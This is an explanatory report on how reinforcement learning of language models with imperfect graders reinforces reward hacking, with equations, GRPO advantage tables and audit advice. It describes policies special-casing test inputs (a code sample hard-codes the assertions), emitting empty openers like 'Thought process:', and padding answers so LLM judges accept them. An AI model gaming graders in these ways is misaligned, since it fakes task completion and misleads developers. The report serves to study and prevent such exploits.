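# Deterministic graders and the reinforcement of discovered exploits

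## What a grader does when a model is trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its mathematics and programming.

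The policy is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one sampled attempt by the policy at a task. The grader is whatever turns a rollout into a reward, and many papers call it a "verifier".

Early systems took their rewards from a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The Tülu 3 training recipe and then *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) spread the practice of checking answers with a program, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports avoiding neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to exploitation in large training runs. But a program checks only the conditions its author wrote, so a response can pass the check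 without doing the task.

### One training step

For example, a policy might have to write a small Python function, `second_largest`, that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The policy can read the task's three assertions, which require the function to return 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, 4 for `[5, 5, 4]` and −7 for `[-1, -7]`. Three is a realistic number, since *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 such tests per task in MBPP, a public collection of short Python exercises.

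Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training method. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, describes its steps. The trainer first samples a group of rollouts for the same task, say eight. Sampling is random, so the eight programs differ. The grader then runs each program on the three inputs and returns 1 if all three outputs match and 0 otherwise. Suppose it accepts three programs and rejects five.

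GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward (3/8, or 0.375) from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.48). The result, called the rollout's advantage, is about +1.29 for each accepted program and −0.77 for each rejected one. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Training repeats this over many tasks for hundreds or thousands of steps.

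Because the advantage is relative, a reward of 1 has no effect by itself. If the grader accepts all eight programs or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The update receives only one number per rollout, and a passing program gets the same number whatever the reason it passed. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

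### A program that special-cases the tests

Suppose that two of the three accepted programs solve the task properly and the last one reads:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [5, 5, 4]:
        return 4
    return -7
```

This program returns −7 for `[10, 20, 30]`, but the test suite doesn't include that list. The suite runs the program on its own three inputs, gets the expected outputs of 2, 4 and −7, and returns 1. Because the procedure doesn't depend on chance or on earlier verdicts, the suite would return 1 both times if the policy submitted the program at step 1 and again at step 10,000. Within the group of eight, the program receives +1.29, the same as the two honest solutions.

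Such programs occur in practice. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, describes chains of `if` statements keyed on the exact inputs the tests use, and checks for them by slightly changing one of those inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues misbehaviour on software engineering tasks, including code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings, local paths or test fixture names. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) groups special-casing with cruder methods, such as deleting the tests or exiting early with a success status, and observes that training reinforces all of them just as it would a real solution.

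An exploit is a recurring kind of response that earns reward without doing the intended task. Exploits of the same kind can appear in programs that share hardly a line, for example if another rollout writes the same trick as a lookup table. The definition does not depend on intent. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that MBPP's tests had accepted during training and a much larger set of tests had rejected. Close to half were verifiably wrong, and these read as honest attempts with a bug that three assertions missed. An accepted wrong response is a false positive, whether it looks like a trick or an honest attempt. False negatives, which are correct responses that the grader rejects, are common among graders that compare text. For example, a checker that expects "1/2" may reject "0.5".

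An exploit is entrenched when most rollouts use it and further training with the same grader does not remove it. This can happen when seven of the eight programs in a group special-case the tests. If the eighth is a correct honest solution, all eight pass, every advantage is zero, and the update does not favor the honest program. If the eighth is an honest attempt with a bug, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so the update makes honest attempts less likely. Little else in training counteracts this. The original version of GRPO penalized drift from the starting model, but Hugging Face sets that penalty to zero by default and describes omitting it as common practice.

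Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) followed the process from start to finish in a deliberately artificial case. Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on short writing tasks and secretly added a bonus whenever the response contained the word "silver". At first almost no rollouts contained it, but then the share climbed to about half within roughly 20 steps. Differences in the bonus within a group were largest around that point, when some rollouts had the word and others didn't, and fell to nearly zero once most rollouts had it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the harm such a process can do on real tasks. In its language-model experiment, which used an imperfect grader that stayed fixed throughout, the average reward rose while correctness fell.

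### Which graders return the same verdict twice

A deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same response, while a stochastic grader may give different verdicts when it grades the same response more than once. Of the four kinds of grader in wide use, people usually run some deterministically and others stochastically.

Test suites run the response and compare its behaviour with expected results. They are deterministic, with small exceptions. A program that passed an hour earlier can fail if a busy machine makes it exceed the time limit, or if the program itself draws random numbers. Answer checkers extract a final answer from the response, tidy its format and compare it with a reference. The simplest example in Hugging Face's manual takes the text inside a box at the end of a solution and returns 1 if it matches the reference character for character. This kind of check is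 also deterministic, so it repeats its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit which found that one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

A learned reward model is a network that reads a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually freeze its weights before training the policy, so identical text receives an identical score, but rewording the text slightly can change the score. In *reWordBench* (2025), a test of how reward models react to rephrasing, editing only a few words drastically changed a leading model's scores and reversed its preference between two responses.

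A language-model judge is a general model that receives a response with grading instructions and writes a verdict. It normally generates the verdict by sampling, which makes it stochastic, and the sampling temperature sets how much chance enters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. About 30% of questions produced the same verdict all 50 times, while for another 28%, more than a fifth of verdicts differed from the majority. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a stress test.

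Lowering the temperature to zero removes much of the variation. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated gradings, depending on the judge, and one judge became deterministic at zero. Yagubyan still found that some verdicts changed at zero, possibly because of how a provider's servers batch requests and round numbers. A judge's determinism therefore depends partly on settings that the person choosing the grader may not control. According to *Graders*, OpenAI's guide to a grading service it is phasing out, users can set the temperature of a model grader unless it is a reasoning model.

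A consistent grader can still be inaccurate. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always preferred the first response it read would be perfectly consistent. They found two judges that came close to this, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which nearly always repeated their verdicts but also markedly favoured responses because of their position. Advice on evaluation tends to treat reproducibility as a plain advantage. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists it among the strengths of code-based graders and lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based ones. That is sensible for measuring a finished model, but during training a reproducible grader also reliably rewards any response that benefits from its mistakes.

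Opacity is separate from randomness. A grader is opaque to the extent that the policy cannot learn the grading rule by reading the task or its surroundings. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, puts a file of test cases in the directory where a coding agent works and withholds a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The withheld tests are opaque but deterministic, and they would reject the special-cased `second_largest` as reliably as the visible ones accept it. A judge whose instructions appear in the task is transparent but stochastic. Even an opaque grader can reinforce behavior that the policy produces by chance. In the "silver" experiment, nobody told the model about the bonus, but a few rollouts happened to contain the word, and the reward reinforced its use.

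### Three things that people call noise

Papers on imperfect graders often speak of "noise", and the word covers at least three situations that affect a policy differently.

One kind of grading error is redrawn at random each time a program is graded. If a judge rejects `second_largest` today and accepts the identical program tomorrow, the difference carries no information about the program and averages out over many rollouts. Another kind is fixed for each task. The three assertions wrongly accept the special-cased program every time they run. Zhang calls this "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task" and contrasts it with the randomly redrawn flips in most robustness studies, which RLVR tolerates up to a rate of about 15% with little loss.

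The last is a score that shifts with features of the response that should not matter. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. One reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, which put Farah below Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. The model would assign the same scores again, so although these gaps look like noise on a chart, Viswanathan and colleagues stress that the policy can learn the pattern and exploit it.

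Grader errors can be random or systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is right. If a fault flipped one verdict in ten regardless of the program, the special-cased program would gain no more from it than any other wrong program. A systematic error depends on some property of the response or the task. The suite makes a systematic error when it accepts the special-cased program because the program's branches match the test inputs. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues.

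The distinction between deterministic and stochastic graders is different from the distinction between systematic and random errors. A judge might accept special-cased programs six times in ten and other wrong programs one time in twenty. Its verdicts vary from one grading to the next, but its error is still systematic because it accepts one kind of wrong program much more often than others.

### The question

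A common hypothesis is that an exploit takes hold more firmly when it is rewarded every time than when it is rewarded only sometimes. With the three-assertion suite, the special-cased program never scores below the rest of its group, so its score never lowers its probability. With a judge that accepts it three times in ten, it would usually score 0, and that 0 would lower its probability in any group where another program passed.

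Training adds up a very large number of small updates, so the average reward may matter more than its regularity. On a hard task where honest attempts succeed one time in ten, an exploit that a judge accepts six times in ten still gets much more reward on average. A grader that rewards an exploit irregularly usually also gives it less reward on average, so comparing a test suite with a judge changes both at once. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies how regularly the exploit is rewarded while keeping the average reward the same.

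An exploit does not necessarily spread even when the grader rewards it every time. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks with the original tests as grader, which accepted the same wrong programs at every appearance. Over the main model's 400 training steps, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference within measurement error. This is partly because training compares programs within a group, and when wrong and right programs in a group both pass, they receive the same reward, so nothing favours the wrong ones. Zhang compared this test suite only with a stricter one that was also deterministic, so the experiment does not show how the same wrong programs would have fared under a grader that accepted them only some of the time.

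## When a repeated reward makes an exploit spread

Whether an exploit spreads depends on how often the grader accepts it compared with the policy's other attempts at the same tasks. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived an equation for how GRPO moves probability between right and wrong responses when the grader makes mistakes. Their algebra works for any two classes of response, so one class can be an exploit and the other can be everything else the policy writes. That substitution and the worked examples based on it are original to this report, not published results.

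### The growth equation

Let h be the share of rollouts that use the exploit, a the probability that the grader accepts the exploit, and s the rate at which it accepts the other rollouts. For example, if 1% of rollouts for `second_largest` special-case the tests, and a judge accepts 60% of those and 20% of the rest, then h = 0.01, a = 0.6 and s = 0.2.

The average reward is q = ha + (1 − h)s, which is 0.204 in the example. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the variance is σ² = q(1 − q), and σ is about 0.40. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by σ, so in a very large group the exploit's average advantage is (a − q)/σ and the other rollouts' is (s − q)/σ. Substituting the formula for q turns these into (1 − h)(a − s)/σ and −h(a − s)/σ. The gap between them is (a − s)/σ, or about 0.99 in the example.

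The next step is to work out what this gap does to the policy. Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of one class, so that h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z slightly makes an exploit rollout more likely, in proportion to 1 − h, and any other rollout less likely, in proportion to h. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages and averages them over the group, which gives

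dz/dt = η h(1 − h)(a − s)/σ

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. A small change in z changes h by h(1 − h) times as much, so

dh/dt = η h²(1 − h)²(a − s)/σ

When h is between 0 and 1, every factor except a − s is positive, so the exploit's share grows when a > s and shrinks when a < s. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which a type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population's average.

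The rate s is often low for reasons unrelated to the grader's quality. If the policy solves a task one time in ten and the grader judges those attempts perfectly, s is 0.1, and any exploit that passes more often than that will grow. The rate a is an average over the exploit's variants, so it can fall between 0 and 1 even with a deterministic grader. For example, the policy may sometimes copy an expected value wrongly when it special-cases the tests.

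### Why a good average grader can still feed an exploit

Rad and colleagues divide responses into right and wrong ones. In their version, the direction of training depends on Youden's J, the rate at which the grader accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin flip. Their equation implies that wrong responses die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. Grading errors that leave J positive only slow learning, so training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader.

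They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight, randomly flipping a test suite's verdicts at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps with unaltered verdicts, it solved 20.8%. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. With J = 0 it reached only 13.4%, and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. Rad and colleagues suggest that this drop may have been partly due to responses growing so long that the software cut them off and scored them zero, which would have lowered the effective J further.

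The experiment is good evidence for the sign rule, but it used random errors, so every wrong program had the same chance of passing, as the derivation also assumes. A real test suite might accept 95% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a high J of 0.90, and still accept a special-cased program every time. On a task that the policy solves 20% of the time, the other rollouts pass at a rate of s = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. The special-cased program has a = 1, so a − s = 0.77 and it spreads quickly. While it is rare, it hardly affects the measured J. Someone choosing a grader should therefore estimate a for each exploit they can think of, as well as the grader's overall J.

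### One exploit in a group of eight

The equation describes very large groups, but we can calculate the advantages in a group of eight directly. Suppose one rollout uses the exploit and the other seven don't. The exploit rollout's advantage depends on whether it passes and on how many of the other seven pass. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so in the two-class model the exploit rollout's advantage alone determines whether the group raises or lowers h.

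| Other rollouts that pass (of 7) | Exploit's advantage if accepted | Exploit's advantage if rejected | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| 2 | +1.29 | −0.58 | 0.31 |
| 4 | +0.77 | −1.00 | 0.56 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −1.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | 1 |

If the other seven fail, an accepted exploit gets the largest advantage a group of this size allows. A rejected one gets nothing, because all eight scores are equal and the group produces no update. If four of the seven pass, an accepted exploit gets an advantage of +0.77 and a rejected one gets −1.00, so the exploit's average advantage is positive only if the grader accepts it more than about 56% of the time.

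The rule that a must exceed s for the exploit to spread is exact even in small groups. If the grader accepts the exploit as often as the other rollouts (a = s), the exploit's scores follow the same distribution as theirs. Because the advantages sum to zero, the exploit's expected advantage is then zero, and any increase in a makes it positive. Group size affects only how fast the exploit's share changes.

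This matters most on hard tasks. Suppose that the other attempts pass 10% of the time and a judge accepts the exploit only 30% of the time. When the judge rejects the exploit, there is a 48% chance that the other seven attempts have also failed, which makes its advantage zero. In most of the remaining rejections, its advantage is −0.38. When the judge accepts the exploit, its advantage averages about 2.1. The expected advantage is +0.47, so training reinforces the exploit even though it fails 70% of the time. On tasks that no honest attempt solves, training reinforces even a very unreliable exploit and never penalises it. A judge that often catches an exploit therefore protects the policy only on tasks where the other attempts pass more often than the exploit does.

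Dividing by σ gives hard tasks more influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, the division gives an improvement on a task with a 5% or 95% pass rate a weight of about 4.6, more than twice the weight at a 50% pass rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so every improvement counts equally and the +2.65 in the table becomes +0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when one rollout passes, omitting the division cuts the advantage by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128.

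Suppose an exploit has a = 0.4 in a training set where half the tasks have s = 0.05 and the other half have s = 0.7. In groups of eight, its expected advantage under GRPO is +0.87 on the first half and −0.59 on the second. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the figures are closer to balance, at +0.31 and −0.26. Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, would slow this exploit but not stop it, because the sign of the advantage on each task still depends on a − s.

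### How fast it spreads, and when it reverses

An exploit also spreads faster the more often the grader accepts it. With s fixed at 0.2, the gap a − s is 0.8 for an exploit that is always accepted, 0.6 at an acceptance rate of 0.8, and 0.3 at 0.5. If σ is ignored, the times the exploit needs to spread are in the ratio 1 : 1.33 : 2.67. Including σ changes the ratio only slightly, to about 1 : 1.32 : 2.59 for an exploit that grows from 1% to half of rollouts, because most of that time passes while the exploit is still rare and σ is close to 0.4 in all three cases. In this model, halving the acceptance rate from 1 to 0.5 makes the exploit take about 2.6 times as long to spread but doesn't prevent it.

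The starting share can matter much more. Because h appears squared, growth is very slow at first, and an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts takes about nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 1%. This factor depends on how the training method changes probabilities. Rad and colleagues also analyse an update that penalises large changes to the policy at each step, which removes the squares and reduces the factor to only 1.5. The direction of growth is the same under both updates, so a − s is a safer guide to whether an exploit will spread than to when.

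The direction can change during training, because s rises as the policy improves at the task and its honest attempts pass more often. Suppose a stays at 0.5 while s climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. The exploit's share grows until s reaches 0.5 halfway through the run, then shrinks. If we again leave out σ, the exploit ends with the share it started with. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy did not adopt an exploit that the grader rewarded only half the time, because its advantage over the alternatives was too small.

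An exploit that the grader always accepts has no such turning point. Its a is 1 and s cannot exceed 1, so a − s never becomes negative, however much the honest attempts improve. This is the clearest difference in the equation between a grader that always rewards an exploit and one that rewards it irregularly.

The reversal also has to come early enough. When the exploit makes up 95% of rollouts, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain nothing else, so the policy has few honest attempts to learn from. In practice, s would probably stop rising long before it reached a. The exploit's share would then stay high, even though better honest attempts could in theory have reduced it.

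*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides evidence that honest success slows the spread of an exploit. It reports 325 GRPO training runs on medium and hard programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set of runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that ran the tests. In another, the check ran only the examples shown in the prompt. Using the loophole earned the same full reward as solving the problem. Deng and colleagues measured the step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits. This step came earlier when training presented the easiest problems first than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering leaves the difficult problems for later, when correct rollouts are rarer and compete only weakly with an exploit the policy has already found. This explanation matches the expected effect of a low s, but they did not test it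 separately.

### What the averaging leaves out

The equation replaces a finite group of rollouts with its average. Real groups contain chance differences, which Rad and colleagues liken to genetic drift and which shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. Deng and colleagues' data give an idea of how large this effect is. They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times with different random seeds and used five of the runs to predict the typical onset step in the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, although the two sets of runs differed only by chance. Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher exploit rate before training did not necessarily reach the halfway point sooner, so the starting rate alone predicts the timing poorly.

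Averaging also overstates the early growth of a rare exploit on a hard task. If the exploit makes up 0.1% of rollouts and nothing else passes, most groups contain no accepted rollout and produce no update. With these groups included, the average push on the exploit's log-odds is about an eighth of the equation's value in groups of 16 and about a quarter in groups of 64. Deng and colleagues observed that more rollouts per problem can make the exploit take over sooner, which they attribute to a better chance of finding it. The larger advantage given to a single success in a larger group probably contributes too.

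Clipping, a standard addition to GRPO, limits how much a single update can change a rollout's probability. Rad and colleagues show that when the learning rate is small, clipping does not alter the direction of the change or, to leading order, its speed. When developers use another standard addition, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the exploit's share settles between its starting value and 1 instead of rising to 1. The share ends up close to 1 if the penalty is weak. A strong penalty keeps it near its starting value but also holds back improvement on the task.

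The two-class version also treats the exploit as a single behaviour. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to classes that contain several variants, where a class's probability changes more slowly when it is divided among many variants. If honest attempts are divided evenly among ten approaches, an exploit that always takes the same form would spread about 5.5 times as fast as one divided evenly among ten forms. The calculation assumes that the policy learns each form separately. If reinforcing one form also makes the others more likely, the exploit behaves more like a single variant.

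### Saturation

When nearly every rollout uses an exploit that the grader always accepts, nearly every group contains eight passes and produces no update. The rewards in such a group have a standard deviation of zero, which leaves the normalised advantage undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups, according to Gupta and Joshi. Groups of eight passes look the same whether the policy uses the exploit or solves the task perfectly.

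The few remaining groups with mixed scores reinforce the exploit further. In the earlier example of one buggy honest attempt among seven special-cased programs, the honest attempt gets a large negative advantage. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary training on correct answers, where the rare failures get increasingly large negative advantages as the pass rate approaches 1.

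Rad and colleagues' formulas for the end of training, applied to the exploit, show that other rollouts also disappear faster when the grader always accepts the exploit. Their share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t when the grader accepts the exploit 90% of the time. With s = 0.2, reducing them to 0.1% of rollouts takes about 71/η steps at full acceptance and 430/η at 90%. A grader that rejects the exploit 10% of the time therefore leaves some honest attempts in the policy's output for about six times as long, which gives the developers more time to notice the problem and more honest attempts to reinforce once they have fixed the grader.

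Irregular reward does not remove a saturated exploit either. When a judge rejects one of eight exploit rollouts, the scores differ, so the update is not zero. But it lowers the probability of one exploit rollout and raises that of the other seven, and in the two-class model these changes cancel. Comparing scores within a group can reveal a better alternative only if the group includes at least one honest attempt. Rad and colleagues make the general point that training cannot create a kind of response that starts with zero probability. An exploit used in exactly 100% of rollouts would be permanent, and at 99.9%, only about one in 125 groups of eight would contain anything else.

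### When the exploit displaces correct responses

The two-class equation treats correct solutions and failed attempts as one class, so it can show an exploit growing at the expense of failures without showing whether it also displaces correct solutions. In Zhang's experiment, wrong programs passed three-assertion test suites every time but did not become more common among the rewarded rollouts. In about 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. Even so, the wrong programs' share of rewarded rollouts did not grow in new runs of 800 steps, twice the original length. For one of the two models in those runs, the statistical test could detect a rise of about 0.4 percentage points per 100 steps. Correct and wrong programs both gained on the failures, and neither clearly gained on the other.

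*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition under which the exploit also gains on correct responses. It splits responses into correct ones, accepted errors (which it calls hacks) and rejected ones, and assumes that the grader accepts every correct response. Hacks and correct responses therefore earn the same reward, so any shift between them comes from how the policy's weights connect them.

For each class, take the direction in the space of the model's weights that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call these vectors v_E for exploits, v_C for correct responses and v_R for rejected ones, and let w be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Then w grows if and only if

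(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + w‖v_E − v_C‖² > 0

The paper calls the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. For example, reinforcing correct programs might make the policy attend more closely to the assertions in the prompt, which would help it special-case them even more than solve the task. The term can also be negative, if getting better at the task makes the exploit relatively less likely. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

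The bias term grows as exploits take a larger share of the accepted responses, which favours a further increase in that share. This feedback loop can still stop, because the vectors change during training and the leakage term may become negative enough to outweigh the bias. The condition gives the direction of change only at the current policy, so it does not predict the whole run. It also assumes exact gradients and leaves out GRPO's division by σ.

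The simplest case in the paper has one prompt and three possible responses (correct, exploit and rejected), each with its own adjustable score. If the exploit is already more common than the correct response, it becomes more common still relative to it. Suppose the policy produces 10% correct responses, 30% exploits and 60% rejected responses. Exploits increase faster than correct responses, but both become more frequent for a while because rejected responses still have plenty of probability to lose. At 15% correct, 70% exploits and 15% rejected, correct responses are becoming rarer while the average reward is still rising. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement at both points.

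More realistic policies can shift toward exploits even when exploits make up a smaller initial share of accepted responses. The paper varied this share in a simulated task with a simple policy. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% responses that the grader would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the initial policy matched the fine-tuning mixture, exploits and correct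 responses started out about equally common, and in the simplest case they would have stayed that way. Exploits probably became dominant because copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, while applying the rules does not, but the experiment did not isolate this cause. The grader's verdicts could not distinguish exploits from correct responses, so the researchers turn to audits by a trusted check.

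Reuse across tasks may also explain why Zhang's wrong programs stayed level while other exploits spread. In Deng and colleagues' runs where the loophole check used only the prompt's examples, programs with ordinary mistakes that happened to pass those examples were fairly common at first. Programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer but came to dominate. One of these returned the right grid-colouring counts for the three example inputs and 0 for everything else. Hard-coding works wherever the prompt shows the examples, so reinforcing it on one problem can raise its probability on others, while an ordinary mistake that passes on one problem usually fails on the next. Deng and colleagues fitted a model of this influence between problems and found that the three problems with the strongest effect on exploits elsewhere had all produced hard-coded or similar shortcut answers. An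 estimate of a for a real training set should therefore take into account how many tasks a trick would pass on, even if it is rare on each of them.

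## Checking a grader before training

Someone choosing a grader can estimate a, s and h before training by using the untrained policy, a few thousand gradings and an oracle, meaning a trusted check of correctness that is impractical to run on every rollout. A sensible order is to measure the grader's consistency, collect the wrong responses it accepts, and then count how often the policy already writes responses of that kind.

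### Grade the same responses repeatedly, then reworded copies

Grading a few hundred of the policy's responses several times each, under the settings that training will use, including the temperature and exact instructions, shows how many receive mixed verdicts. A response that a judge accepts five times out of five could still have a true acceptance rate as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Twenty acceptances in a row raise that lower limit to 86%, and fifty raise it to 94%.

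The next step is to grade copies of each response that keep the answer but change the wording or layout. For `second_largest`, a copy might rename the variables or replace the `if` statements with a lookup table. A test suite should return the same verdict on every copy, but graders that score the text itself often return different verdicts.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on answers rewritten so that their mathematical meaning was unchanged by construction. Every rejection was therefore an error, with no need for anyone to adjudicate it. Over 307,420 verdicts, the most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Because these checkers are deterministic, regrading identical text would have shown perfect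 agreement and revealed neither the errors nor the disagreements. A policy can learn to work around such rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite one that answered in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

The exploits that researchers have documented in learned graders don't fit well with the common view of these graders as unsteady targets, whose verdict on one response can change between gradings. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, one of which went wrong. In that run, a four-billion-parameter model answered questions from the public HotpotQA set, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a different set of factual questions, which it had never trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

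Su then examined a fixed sample of 150 of those questions at the end of training. The judge marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write headers, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. The judge sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 0.5, so they could vary, but when Su ran it on the same responses five times, 95% to 97% of them got the same grade every time.

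Su exposed the judge's weakness by having GPT-4o add headers and bullets to the answers of models that had not learned the trick, without changing what the answers said. Their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. The untrained version of the same model went from 5.3% to 17.3%, so this test would have revealed the problem before training began. Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt at temperature 0 and has not seen the exploit since. The new judge should be more repeatable than the old one, which goes against the idea that repeatability lets exploits in. But Su changed the prompt and the temperature together, so their effects can't be separated.

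Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, as the judge, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:".

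Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Depending on the question set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% to 91% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 1.5% to 29% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on none in a set of general questions. A developer therefore has to run this test on the training tasks, since results on other questions are a poor guide. An exploit that is accepted only 67% of the time can still spread wherever the policy's other attempts pass less often.

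A judge that accepts the empty response 67% of the time on average might accept it every time on two-thirds of the questions, or two-thirds of the time on every question. In the first case the exploit is always accepted (a = 1) on most tasks, so honest attempts can never overtake it there. Grading the empty response repeatedly on each question would distinguish the two cases, which can't be done from the averages in Zhao and colleagues' results.

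The judge's prompt also matters. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average acceptance rate for the empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. On a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Accuracy on labelled examples is a poor substitute for these tests. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a two-part grader. A small language model reconsidered whatever a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning the small model as a verifier raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. At each checkpoint, they used GPT-4o as an oracle to grade responses to 1,000 training questions.

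The two scores agreed until about step 450. Then the training reward surged while the oracle's score did not, and late in the run the oracle's score fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. With the original, less accurate version of the small model, the training reward stayed close to the oracle's score throughout.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the answers made of empty symbols, and the original accepted 23.6%. This small difference hardly explains why the policies learned to exploit only the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original's weaknesses. A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning accepted only 0.2% of the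 empty-symbol answers, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's for the whole run.

These probes can therefore identify a very robust verifier, but a moderately bad score isn't enough to predict whether a particular policy will find the weakness.

### Collect the wrong responses that the grader accepts

To find a grader's false positives, researchers can sample responses from the policy on the training tasks and run the oracle on those the grader accepts. The ones the oracle rejects are false positives. To tell whether these errors are random or systematic, researchers can take all the wrong responses, including those the grader rejected, and compare acceptance rates across tasks, formats, lengths and recurring phrases. If the errors are random, every group has about the same rate. A systematic error shows up as a group with a much higher one.

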